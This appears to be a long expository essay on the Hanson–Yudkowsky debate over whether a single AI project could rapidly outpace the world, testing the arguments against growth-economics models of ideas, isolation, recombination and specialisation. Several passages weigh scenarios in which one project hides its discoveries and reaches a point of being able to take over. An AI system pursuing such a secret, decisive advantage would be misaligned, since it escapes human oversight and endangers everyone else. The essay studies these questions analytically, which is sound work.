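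The gains from better algorithms are easier to measure cleanly in chess. The program Deep Rybka 3 used about a fifth of the computing power of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but was rated about 500 points higher. Better algorithms can thus bring large gains without better hardware. But people wrote those algorithms, so we can't infer from this comparison whether a program could have found them.

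### Why one project might keep its gains

Even very high returns could make everyone's AI improve together, so the argument for a local takeoff needs a separate premise about who benefits. Yudkowsky asks why, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the most advanced country hasn't left all the others behind. He answers that knowledge crosses borders. When he was writing, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. But chimpanzees fell further and further behind our ancestors because the genes that improved our ancestors' brains never reached them.

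To stay ahead, an AI project must therefore be more like a species than a country. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why it might be. AI designs could differ so much that an improvement to one is useless in another. The leading projects could keep their results secret. Returns could also be so high that a seven-day lead becomes decisive before anyone can copy the leader. He gives an extreme example that he doesn't believe in himself: if a simple trick produced superintelligence five seconds after someone found it, the runner-up would be very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds.

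The argument depends mostly on speed. Yudkowsky says he leans towards a local takeoff mainly because he expects large returns, and less because AI designs are incompatible. Someone who expects only moderate returns would have to rely on incompatibility and secrecy, which Yudkowsky is less sure about. He concedes that chess programs improved faster once programmers began to publish their code, and says this moved him significantly towards taking a shared takeoff seriously.

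Without a barrier to sharing, being small is a serious handicap. In a post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky calculates that a group that creates 1% of the progress it uses, and gets the rest from outside, would speed up its overall progress by only 0.5% if it became 50% more productive. To gain more, it has to carry out more of the process itself.

Yudkowsky then describes three landscapes that a technology might have:

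- Smooth: nobody pulls far ahead, even if nobody shares.
- Steep: if nobody shares, one participant pulls ahead by compounding its gains and dominates the rest. If they share, each controls too little of the progress to do so.
- Cliffs: even if everyone shares everything up to some date, the next discovery gives whoever makes it the option of taking over.

A made-up example shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose twenty equal projects each make discoveries that improve AI by 1% a month, and any project can use any discovery it hears about. If all of them share, every project improves by 20% a month. If one project cuts itself off completely, it improves by 1% a month while the others improve by 19%, and after a year the others are about seven times better. But if that project reads everyone else's discoveries and hides its own, it still improves by 20% a month, and after a year it is about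 11% ahead. At a cliff, one discovery might make its finder a hundred times better overnight. The others, improving by 19% a month, would need more than two years to reach that level unless they made the discovery too.

Yudkowsky thought that the landscape for molecular nanotechnology was probably steep and that the one for AI had cliffs. Hanson answered that people can turn almost any technology into a winner-take-all contest by expecting it to be one, so anyone who says AI is far more prone to this than every earlier technology needs a very good additional argument. Yudkowsky thinks such expectations can be self-fulfilling only in the steep landscape.

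Smooth progress so far doesn't rule out a sudden jump later, so we can only check each possible cause of a jump separately. Yudkowsky suggested that if thinking alone could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold solved much of that problem in 2020, but the nanotechnology has not followed. AlphaFold is a specialised program, and there has been no superintelligence to use its results, so this shows only that predicting protein structures is not enough by itself to cause a sudden jump.

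### A division of labour inside one project

Hanson's argument about autarky depends on an isolated project being short of specialists. But an AI project could run many thousands of copies of its system and give them different jobs, such as designing experiments, writing code and looking for mistakes. This is the best reply to Hanson because it is consistent with the idea that people get rich by specialising and exchanging, but places the specialists inside the project.

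Yudkowsky compares a fast AI to a civilisation in a locked box with slow internet access. Its members would have advantages over people. A project could copy its best AI researcher as many times as its computers allowed, whereas human scientists need many years of schooling and nobody knows how to reproduce the most remarkable ones. The copies might also share what they know directly, without explaining it in words, and they would not need to sleep.

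To show how badly people combine their abilities, Yudkowsky describes a 1999 chess match between Kasparov and a team of over fifty thousand people, who voted on each move over the internet. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online forums during the game, which he admits weakens the evidence substantially. The match now looks more like evidence for the value of exchanging ideas, since Kasparov could read the team's ideas while keeping his own private.

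Copies of one system may lack variety, which is much of what makes exchange worthwhile. A nurse, a farmer and a lens grinder have useful things to tell one another because they have spent years doing different work. A thousand copies with the same training start with the same facts and blind spots. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 30% chance of overlooking a flaw in a design. All ten will miss it about six times in a million if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if they are identical and look at the design in the same way. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because a project can give them different instructions and material to study.

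Copies can also become different through experience. One that spends the equivalent of ten years on battery chemistry will learn things that the others don't know, but it will need batteries as well as time to think. The need for physical resources varies by field. Yudkowsky contrasts mathematics, where thinking speed is almost the only limit, with astronomy, where faster astronomers would still have to wait for telescope time. He also notes that most laboratories close overnight, which suggests that researchers' time is usually scarcer than instrument time. An internal division of labour is therefore more convincing for software that the copies can test on their own computers than for products that have to work for other people.

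An argument that relies on the number of minds fits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's other views. He ranks better-designed minds above faster or larger ones, and ranks all of these above having more minds. He also thinks that science has gained surprisingly little from its growing number of scientists. If that is true of research in general, the outside world benefits less from having more researchers than Hanson supposes, but the project's thousands of copies also help it less. Yudkowsky mostly blames human institutions, which copies could do without, though he says that the sociology of science is not really his field. A more direct test would compare teams of copies of one model with equally large teams of different models on unsolved problems, and check whether adding more copies keeps helping.

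### Hanson's objections about innovation and resources

If rival developers have similar systems, they can also run thousands of copies. Hanson's main objection to a local takeoff is similar. Better software helps people write better software, but it gives the project little lead if it helps outsiders nearly as much as insiders. Outsiders are already trying hard to innovate, so Hanson asks what would let a team with a tiny share of the world's resources innovate faster than all of them combined. The team can keep its improvements secret to stop others from building on them, but it then gives up the income from selling them, which it could have used to grow.

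Part of Hanson's case, including his betterness joke, assumes that "intelligence" is only a label for being good at many separate mental tasks. If so, there is no single place to improve it. We can test that conclusion by checking whether one change to an AI system improves many unrelated abilities at once. Training larger language models on more text has done so, which counts against Hanson here. But this training has taken enormous computing power, which a project with tiny resources wouldn't have.

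The list in *The Age of Em* is easier to check. Seven of the fifteen points that Muehlhauser reproduces are directly about innovation or research funding, and all seven are empirical claims.

| Hanson's claim | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| The high-level architecture of AI systems has mattered only modestly | Train old and new architectures with the same data and computing power, then compare them |
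| New proposals for AI architectures are increasingly rare | Count the proposals made each year that other researchers later adopted |
| Progress in algorithms seems to come from progress in hardware | See whether algorithms keep improving where researchers' computing power stays fixed |
| Society may underfund research, but not vastly | Estimate what an extra dollar of research returns to society |
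| Most economic progress does not come from basic research | Trace productivity gains in a sample of industries to their sources |
| Most progress in research does not come from a few geniuses | Measure how much a field slows when its leading researchers leave |
| Intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work | Compare how strongly test scores predict output in research and in other jobs |

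Hanson cites studies for only two of the seven claims, those about hardware and funding. His claim about architecture should be tested again, because he published it in 2016, a year before researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. A comparison now might well find that architecture matters more than he thought. But Google published the design and its competitors adopted it within a few years, so the breakthrough did not stay within one organisation.

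The claim about hardware is the most damaging to Yudkowsky's argument if it is true, because the AI he describes makes its early gains with computing power it already has or can quickly rent. If researchers find better algorithms mainly by testing ideas on ever more powerful machines, a project with a fixed stock of computers will soon slow down. The chess ratings don't settle this, because although Deep Rybka 3 needed less computing power than Deep Blue, its programmers could test their ideas on computers that had been getting cheaper for years.

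The claims about geniuses and basic research count against a lone inventor with a brilliant idea, but much less against an AI that does the ordinary work of thousands of engineers. Even a perfect study of how test scores affect output would cover only the human range, so we couldn't use it to estimate what a mind well outside that range would add to research.

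## Why growth depends on how many people share ideas

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how much a project loses by doing without other people's discoveries. Since 1990, economists have built models that let us calculate this loss. The models treat ideas as nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent others from using it, so a larger group of people who share their discoveries has more of them to use. The models differ in how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones, which determines whether a small isolated group grows more slowly forever or only ends up further behind.

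These models are all versions of the growth equation $dA/dt = kA^p$, where $A$ is technology and $p$ is the strength of its feedback on itself. They replace the unexplained $k$ with a term that depends on how many people share ideas.

### Romer: more researchers, faster growth

In the model that Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, set out, firms pay for research because they expect to profit from new products. A patent stops competitors from making the patented product, but it doesn't stop them from reading the patent and learning something that helps them design a different one. Every researcher can therefore use the whole stock of knowledge. If $H_A$ is the amount of human capital in research, meaning skills from education and training, then

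$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta H_A A$$

where $\delta$ measures how productive researchers are. The power on technology is exactly one, so the growth rate is simply $\delta H_A$. If a million researchers produce growth of 2% a year, half a million produce 1% a year, and the difference never goes away.

Romer acknowledges that much depends on that power. He calls unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and says he chose a power of one partly for mathematical convenience and partly because he saw no recent evidence that research opportunities were running out.

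He also compares two identical countries that exchange nothing with the same two countries fully integrated. The growth rate in his full model is

$$g = \frac{\delta H - \Lambda\rho}{1 + \sigma\Lambda}$$

Here $H$ is all the human capital in the economy, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\sigma$ is their reluctance to let consumption vary over time, and $\Lambda$ is a constant that depends on how firms produce goods. Suppose $\delta H$ is 6%, $\rho$ is 2%, and $\sigma$ and $\Lambda$ are both 1. Each isolated country then grows at 2% a year, with a third of its human capital in research. If the countries had always been integrated, $H$ would be twice as large and growth would be 5%. Growth more than doubles because research pays better in the larger economy, so it attracts a larger share of human capital, 42%. A country a third as large as these wouldn't grow at all, because its research would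 be too slow to repay the cost.

Because the number of skilled people matters rather than total population, Romer argues that even China and India can't use their size as a substitute for trade. As evidence, he cites Kenneth Sokoloff's finding that patenting in the early nineteenth-century United States rose sharply in counties that gained access to a canal or navigable river. This supports the claim that connection encourages invention, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shared ideas. A canal also brings customers, and a larger market makes it more worthwhile to patent something people would have invented anyway.

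### Kremer: more people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, applied a similar equation to the last million years. He assumed that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population. Technology then grows at the rate $cN$, where $N$ is population and $c$ is inventiveness per person.

He combined this with an assumption from Thomas Malthus, that better technology led to more people rather than richer people for most of history. With a fixed amount of land, output is $AN^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is less than one because each additional farmer adds less than the one before. Output per person is $A/N^{1-\alpha}$. If population always rises until output per person is back where it started, $N^{1-\alpha}$ must grow as fast as $A$. Population therefore grows $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology:

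$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{c}{1-\alpha}\,N$$

The growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so a population twice as large should grow at twice the rate. Kremer checked this against estimates of world population and found that each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher.

| Date | World population | Actual growth per year | Growth at 0.52 points per billion |
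|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The estimates before 200 BC rest on archaeology and are rough, but leaving them out hardly changes the result. Using eleven evenly spaced periods instead roughly doubles the 0.52. The rule clearly breaks down at the end of the table. In 1960 three electrical engineers extrapolated a similar curve and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, people in richer countries had fewer children. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes the earlier process as a feedback loop from ideas to output to people and back to ideas, and says the link from output to people broke around 1880.

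Kremer also considered whether technology could have accelerated by improving itself, with population having no effect on invention. To fit the record, the power on technology would then have to be about 4, so every doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate, so Kremer concludes that the power is no higher than one. His separate comparison of landmasses that had no contact with one another also supports an effect of population. If he is right, the long acceleration in human history depended on a growing number of people and is not an example of technology accelerating by itself.

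In Kremer's model, a country's technological progress depends on how many people make inventions that can eventually reach it, even after a very long delay. Kremer notes that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was much richer, because Belgium could make good use of technology invented elsewhere. We can use a country's own population to predict how fast its technology will advance only if the country is cut off from outside inventions.

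### Jones: the same growth rate at a lower level

Romer's equation fits twentieth-century U.S. growth poorly. The share of American workers in research and development roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, so growth should have at least tripled too. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports that output per person grew by 1.95% a year from 1950 to 1994, barely faster than the 1.75% of 1870 to 1929. Growth slowed within the later period, from 2.20% in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74% after 1970.

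Charles Jones proposed a modified model in 1995. A short later paper, Jones (1998), in *Growth*, sets a simple version of it beside Romer's. With $L$ for the number of researchers,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L A^{p}, \qquad p < 1$$

Jones writes the power as $\phi$. If $\phi$ is between zero and one, past discoveries help researchers, but not enough to keep growth going by themselves. If $\phi$ is negative, past discoveries make new ones harder to find.

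The long-run growth rate follows in two steps. First, divide both sides by $A$:

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{\delta L}{A^{1-p}}$$

This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Suppose the number of researchers grows at a rate $n$ and technology at a rate $g$. The bottom then grows at $(1-p)g$, so $(1-p)g = n$, or

$$g = \frac{n}{1-p}$$

Growth also tends to return to this rate. If technology grows faster for a while, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top, and progress slows again.

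If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, technology grows by 4% a year with a power of 0.5, by 2% with a power of zero, and by 1% with a power of minus 1. These rates depend on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. If that number stops growing, the growth rate of technology gradually falls to zero. In Romer's model, by contrast, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever.

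The number of researchers does affect the level of technology. Setting the fraction equal to $n/(1-p)$ and solving for $A$ gives

$$A = \left(\frac{\delta(1-p)}{n}\,L\right)^{\frac{1}{1-p}}$$

If the power is minus 1, the exponent is one half. A group with a tenth as many researchers as the rest of the world then has technology that is lower by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If the number of researchers grows at the same rate in both places, both technologies also grow at the same rate.

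Many economists disliked the implication that subsidies for research can't change long-run growth. Several proposed models in which a larger population develops more kinds of products, so that each product has as many researchers as before. More research effort per product can then raise growth permanently, but a larger population no longer speeds up progress on each product. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, larger populations have faster growth again, as in Romer's model. If it rises faster, each product has fewer and fewer researchers, and long-run growth again depends on population growth. These models also suggest that a small group could keep up by working on only a few products, though it would then have to buy the others from someone else.

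### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) tested the assumption of constant returns to research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it, which is constant in Romer's model. In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If discoveries are proportional to research effort, a company that still had its 1970s research staff would have needed about 36 years for a doubling that the industry achieved in two.

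Over 40 years, chip density doubled about 20 times while the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, or by about 16% from one doubling to the next. This gives a power of about 0.8 for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same research when they say that the power in such industries is well below one, but 0.8 looks closer to one than their wording suggests. The estimate also depends on what we measure. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its density, the power for usefulness is about 0.6.

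Alexey Guzey and others objected in a 2021 critique that the general finding of falling research productivity depends on how we measure progress. Suppose ten researchers raise productivity from 100 to 102 in one year, and ten later researchers raise it from 200 to 202. Research has become half as productive if we measure the gains in percentages, but is equally productive if we measure them in points. Percentages are the right measure only if we expect technology to grow by a constant percentage.

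### Growth by steady additions

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) argue in *Is Growth Additive?* that we shouldn't expect this. (Jones here is Callum Jones, an economist at the US Federal Reserve.) They study total factor productivity, which is the part of output not explained by the quantities of labour and capital, and economists' usual measure of technology. If we set US productivity at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% once productivity had doubled after 40 years, and about 1% after 60 years. On this view, the productivity slowdown comes from adding the same amount each year to a growing total.

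To test this, Jones and colleagues used US data from 1890 to 2022 to compare an additive model, in which productivity grows by a steady amount, with one in which it grows by a steady percentage. Both models allowed the trend to change over time. They initially gave the percentage model a 90% chance of being better, then updated that figure based on how well each model forecast productivity ten years ahead. By the end of the period, they assigned almost all the probability to the additive model. It also had smaller forecast errors in 22 of 23 countries. In Taiwan, productivity rose in almost a straight line through years usually described as miracle growth. The results for China were ambiguous.

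In the growth equation, if constant research effort produces constant additions to technology, the power on the existing stock of ideas is zero, meaning that the stock neither helps nor hinders the search for new ideas. Jones and colleagues conclude that the power for the economy as a whole is close to zero. But research effort has not been constant. If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year while technology grows by 1%, constant additions require a power of minus 2, because each researcher contributes less every year. Jones and colleagues note that research effort is hard to measure, since formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovative activity and figures for it are usually missing before the Second World War. They therefore work from productivity alone, and accept that their result doesn't explain why more research hasn't produced faster growth.

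A power this low counts against Romer's equation but not Charles Jones's. His model allows any power below one and produces steady percentage growth only when the number of researchers grows steadily. Callum Jones and his colleagues could not rule out models that curve upwards more gently than the exponential one. Kremer also considered constant additions per person as an extreme case and found that population growth would then rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population, which is still consistent with the historical acceleration.

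The amount added to productivity each year has also changed. In the US data it rose from about 0.02 to about 0.07 around the 1930s (with 1890 productivity set at 1), and earlier work by Philippon found other breaks around 1650 and 1830. Jones and colleagues connect these jumps to new inventions that work well together with existing ones. If so, technology does feed back on itself over centuries, though we can't see it in the decades between jumps. Seventy or ninety years of straight-line growth would then not show that the feedback is always zero.

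### What isolation costs

Suppose a group with a tenth of the world's researchers cuts itself off. It keeps everything the world knew on that day, and the rest of the world replaces the researchers it lost. World technology grows at 1% a year. In Romer's case, the number of researchers is constant everywhere. In Jones's case, it grows by 2% a year everywhere, and the power is minus 1.

| Years after the split | World's lead, Romer | World's lead, Jones | Isolated group's growth, Romer | Isolated group's growth, Jones |
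|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 times | 1.09 times | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 0.1% | 0.23% |
| 100 | 2.5 times | 2.1 times | 0.1% | 0.45% |
| 200 | 6.0 times | 2.9 times | 0.1% | 0.86% |
| 400 | 37 times | 3.2 times | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The models' predictions differ completely for the distant future but are almost identical for the first 50 years. In both, the group's growth drops to a tenth of the world's on the day it leaves. The recovery in Jones's model takes centuries, which is too slow to help a project meant to overtake everyone within a few years.

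A lower level of technology can put a group far behind even if its growth rate is the same. At 1% growth a year, a gap of 3.2 times is about 115 years of progress. With a power of zero, the gap would be ten times, but technology would grow at 2% a year, so the group would still be about 115 years behind. The delay is the same because the number of researchers determines the long-run level of technology in Jones's model, and the group has as many researchers as the world had 115 years earlier.

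These figures assume that ten times as many researchers make ten times as many discoveries. If they often duplicate one another's work and make only 3.2 times as many, the final gap with a power of minus 1 shrinks from 3.2 times to 1.8 times. The group can also put more of its people into research. If it raises the share from 1% to 10%, it has as many researchers as a population ten times larger with the old share, and gives up only about 9% of its other output. It can make an increase this large only once, since the share cannot exceed 100%.

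The group also has to keep its research force growing as fast as the world's. If that rate is 2% a year, the force must double every 35 years. This is difficult for a closed community with a limited population, though perhaps not for one whose researchers are computer programs.

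## Why parts that improve one another can grow faster than parts alone

The equations of Romer and Jones count researchers without describing what researchers get from one another. A hundred chemists count the same as fifty chemists and fifty glassmakers. Other economists have modelled how people combine ideas, sell one another goods, copy better methods or divide up the work. In their models, how much people lose by being isolated depends on which of these matters most.

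### Combining ideas

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Martin Weitzman models every new idea as a successful combination of two old ones. He based this on Edison, who tried thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb before he found a filament that worked. Each new idea can then be combined with others. Once there were light bulbs, people could invent desk lamps and headlights.

From $n$ ideas, one can form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Two societies with 10 ideas each and none in common have 45 pairs apiece, or 90 in total. If they pool their 20 ideas, they have 190 pairs. Each of the extra 100 pairs joins an idea from one society to an idea from the other, so neither society could have tried it alone.

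*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on Weitzman's model, uses invented numbers to show how such a process can explode. A society starts with 100 ideas and tests every pair, and 1% of the pairs work. In each later round, it tests the new pairs that its latest discoveries make possible. The table follows this rule and rounds down.

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Ideas found | Growth of the stock |
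|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 | 840% |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million | 8,700% |

If the same 100 ideas are split evenly between two societies that never meet, each society finds 12 new ideas in its first round, 6 in the second and 3 in the third, and stops at 74 (or at about 90, if fractions of an idea count). A new idea can pair with every idea already in the stock, so at a success rate of 1% it leads to one more idea, on average, only if the stock is about 100. Neither society's stock gets that large, so both run out of new pairs to try, even though they have plenty of time and effort left.

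A group that cuts itself off from the world is much better off if it takes a copy of everything already known. Suppose two groups share 20 ideas and have tested all the pairs, and each then finds 10 more ideas in secret. If they pooled their ideas, they would have 590 untested pairs, compared with 245 for each group apart. Each group loses only the pairs that involve the other's new ideas, so the loss starts at zero and grows as the other group discovers more.

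The explosive growth in the table also depends on someone testing the possible ideas. In the article's example, each test costs $1 million. The output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That is more than enough for round 6, but round 7 would take over seven years. This illustrates Weitzman's main point, that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn many possible ideas into something usable, rather than a shortage of ideas.

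Once testing limits discovery, a society that can afford 21 million tests a year finds 210,000 ideas a year, however many pairs are waiting to be tested. If its budget never rises, it adds the same number of ideas to its stock each year, which corresponds to a power of zero in the growth equation. Weitzman's model instead produces steady percentage growth because each invention raises income, and people spend part of the extra income on more tests. An isolated laboratory with nothing to sell would lack that source of growth, even if it had more ideas than it could ever use.

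Joining two societies at this stage still lets each use what the other finds and saves both from testing the same pair. The new pairs it makes possible now help only if researchers can tell in advance which ones look promising, because they then have more to choose from.

How much more parts gain by improving one another depends on how good the best combinations are. In Charles Jones's 2021 model, ideas can combine in any number, and the productivity of the combinations follows a bell curve centred on zero. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* calculates how many attempts an inventor needs, on average, to beat the current best. It takes two attempts when the current best has a productivity of 0, about six when it is 1, and more than three million when it is 5. The number of combinations grows rapidly, but so does the difficulty of finding a better one, and Jones shows that the two can balance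 to give steady exponential growth.

The same curve can be used to estimate roughly how much productivity groups would lose by staying isolated. With 266 ideas there are about $10^{80}$ possible combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The best of that many draws from a bell curve has a productivity of about 19. If two groups with 266 different ideas each join up, they have about $10^{160}$ combinations, and the best has a productivity of about 27. Multiplying the number of combinations by $10^{80}$ therefore improves the best technology by about 41%.

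Jones assumes that people can sort through all these combinations without effort, and that only developing the promising ones takes work. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl assumed in 2018 that sorting gets harder as the number of ideas grows, and in their model progress slows but never stops. They expect AI to help with the search for a time, but doubt that any machine could keep up with the number of combinations forever.

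Some evidence suggests that invention works by combination. *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress* (Klein, 2015) quotes a study of patents in which most new patents combine existing ideas, even though fundamentally new technologies have become much rarer. But a count of combinations doesn't measure their value or show whether the inventors could have found equally good ones with fewer ideas to draw on. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use random tinkering with existing goods to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, a process that has not changed for at least 200,000 years is certain to produce a takeoff after a very long period of slow change. This pattern fits history, but because the takeoff is certain, the model can't explain why it came when and where it did.

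### Trading goods and trading ideas

Two countries can trade without either learning how the other makes its goods. In *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth* (1991), Luis Rivera-Batiz and Paul Romer found that whether such trade raises growth depends on the inputs used in research.

Suppose first that research needs only skilled people and existing knowledge, as in Romer's model. The two identical countries from the earlier example each grow at 2% a year in isolation. If they begin to trade goods but not ideas, an inventor can sell to twice as many customers, so a new design is worth twice as much. But manufacturers also have twice as many kinds of machine to work with, so they can pay skilled people twice as much. Skilled people therefore have no reason to move from manufacturing to research. Output jumps because of the new machines, but growth stays at 2%.

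If the countries also exchange ideas, and have discovered different things, every researcher can build on twice as much knowledge. That alone would raise growth to 4%, and people moving into research would raise it to 5%, the same rate as under full integration.

Suppose that research uses the same mix of machines, materials and workers as the rest of the economy. Researchers then benefit from other people's knowledge through the goods they buy. A biologist, for example, can use a microscope without knowing any optics. Trade in goods is enough to raise growth in this case, because a design has more customers but costs no more to develop. If the return on research rises from 4% to 6%, growth in the same example rises from 2% to 4%. Exchanging ideas as well adds nothing to long-run growth.

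Real research uses both papers and equipment such as microscopes, in proportions that vary by field. A mathematician would lose more from a ban on foreign journals than from a ban on foreign goods, while the reverse could easily be true for a chip designer.

Trade also discourages people from inventing the same thing twice. An inventor in a closed country can profit from a machine that already exists abroad, but in an open market they would have to compete with its original maker. In a companion paper, *International Trade with Endogenous Technological Change* (1991), Rivera-Batiz and Romer show that when similar regions, such as Europe and North America, start from free trade, restricting trade between them always reduces worldwide growth. This may not hold between a rich region with many researchers and a poor one with hardly any.

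### Learning from people who know more

In a 2014 model by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll, people become more productive only by copying more productive people they meet. Looking for such people takes time away from work, so people search less the more productive they are, and the most productive spend their time producing.

The growth rate is easy to work out if everyone searches equally. Suppose each person meets others at a rate of $\alpha$ per year, and that the share of people with productivity above some high level $z$ is proportional to $z^{-1/\theta}$, where a larger $\theta$ means more people far above the average. Nearly everyone is below $z$, so nearly every meeting with someone above it lifts another person over the line. The share above $z$ therefore grows at the rate $\alpha$, and the productivity that any given share of people exceeds grows at

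$$g = \alpha\theta$$

With one meeting every 20 years, $\alpha$ is 5%. If $\theta$ is 0.4, productivity then grows by 2% a year, and halving the number of meetings halves that rate.

This can go on forever only because the model assumes there is always somebody more productive to learn from. A real group has a best member, so if five potters who make 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40 pots a day learn only from one another, all of them will eventually make 40 and learning will stop. Growth at the frontier requires somebody to have a new idea.

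Francisco Buera and Ezra Oberfield added this in 2020. In their model, a new idea combines an insight from someone else with an original part, and its productivity is

$$q = z\,(q')^{\beta}$$

where $q'$ is the productivity of the person who supplied the insight, $z$ is the original part, and $\beta$, between zero and one, measures how much the source matters. If $\beta$ is 0.5, an insight from someone four times as productive gives an idea that is twice as good. People in a closed country can learn only from each other, and the country's stock of knowledge then follows the same equation as in Jones's model, with $\beta$ as the power. Its growth fades unless the number of people who have ideas keeps growing.

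Trade brings people into contact with better foreign producers, whose goods they can take apart and study. Buera and Oberfield fitted the model to post-war data. In their preferred version, the gains from trade are more than twice those in a model where ideas don't spread. This estimate depends on $\beta$, which is hard to measure directly.

In both models, those who are behind gain the most from contact, which is awkward for Hanson's argument. The potter who makes 40 pots loses nothing by leaving the other four. A project that led the world in everything it needed would also lose little by cutting itself off, at least until others overtook it somewhere. But a project that leads the world in software may still have much to learn from others about power stations.

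### Dividing the work

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits it more. A big city has hundreds of family doctors who do much the same work, although it has enough patients for each of them to concentrate on a few diseases. If they did, a patient with three complaints would need three doctors, who would have to talk to one another.

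In Becker and Murphy's model, a larger team allows each member to specialise more, but also costs more to coordinate. For a simple version, let output per person in a team of $n$ people be

$$y = a\sqrt{n} - cn$$

where $a$ is general knowledge and $c$ is the cost of coordination. If $a$ is 10 and $c$ is 0.5, the best team has 100 people, who produce 50 each. Doubling the cost of coordination shrinks the best team to 25 people, and they produce only 25 each.

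With the original cost, an isolated group of 25 people would produce 37.5 each, a quarter less than people in a team of 100, the best size. A group of 10,000 would lose nothing, because it could form a hundred teams of that size. On these numbers, Hanson's division of labour doesn't need to be worldwide.

That can change slowly as knowledge grows, because knowledge makes specialisation more valuable. If $a$ doubles to 20, the best team has 400 people, who produce 200 each, whereas an isolated group of 100 would produce 150 each. A group that was once large enough to be self-sufficient can become too small without losing a single member. (A project made up of copies of one program might escape this by making more copies, and cheap coordination among them would raise the best size of the team further.)

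Large teams of researchers face a similar problem. Ord describes a "stepping-on-toes effect" in Jones's model. Twice as many researchers working at the same time produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If research output rises with the number of researchers to the power 0.7, doubling a team raises its output by about 62%. Separate teams don't avoid the duplication, since they can't tell what the others have already tried.

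### When a whole network accelerates

Davidson and colleagues give a general condition for growth in a network of sectors where research in one can make research in the others more productive. Take two sectors, say computers and materials, with technology levels $A_1$ and $A_2$:

$$\frac{dA_1}{dt} = k\,A_1^{0.6}A_2^{0.5}, \qquad \frac{dA_2}{dt} = k\,A_1^{0.5}A_2^{0.6}$$

If computers improve by 1%, the amount of new computer technology per year rises by 0.6% and the amount of new materials technology by 0.5%. Materials have the same effects in reverse. We can collect these elasticities in a table with one row and one column for each sector, which is the feedback matrix:

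$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Growth in the network is self-accelerating if the dominant eigenvalue of this matrix is greater than one. Suppose every sector improves by a small percentage, with the percentages chosen so that each sector's output of new technology rises by the same multiple of its own improvement. That multiple is the dominant eigenvalue, and it plays the same role for the network as the power $p$ does for a single technology.

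Here the right choice is to improve both sectors equally. If both improve by 1%, the output of new technology in each rises by 0.6% plus 0.5%, or 1.1%. The eigenvalue is 1.1, so growth accelerates. If the sectors don't interact, each has only its own 0.6, and its growth slows. Both cases in the table start at a level of 1 with growth of 10% a year.

| Year | Level, joined | Growth, joined | Level, separate | Growth, separate |
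|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 9.3 | 12.5% | 4.3 | 5.6% |
| 50 | 1,024 | 20% | 16 | 3.3% |
| 80 | 10 million | 50% | 36 | 2.4% |

(The equation for the joined sectors reaches infinity in year 100.)

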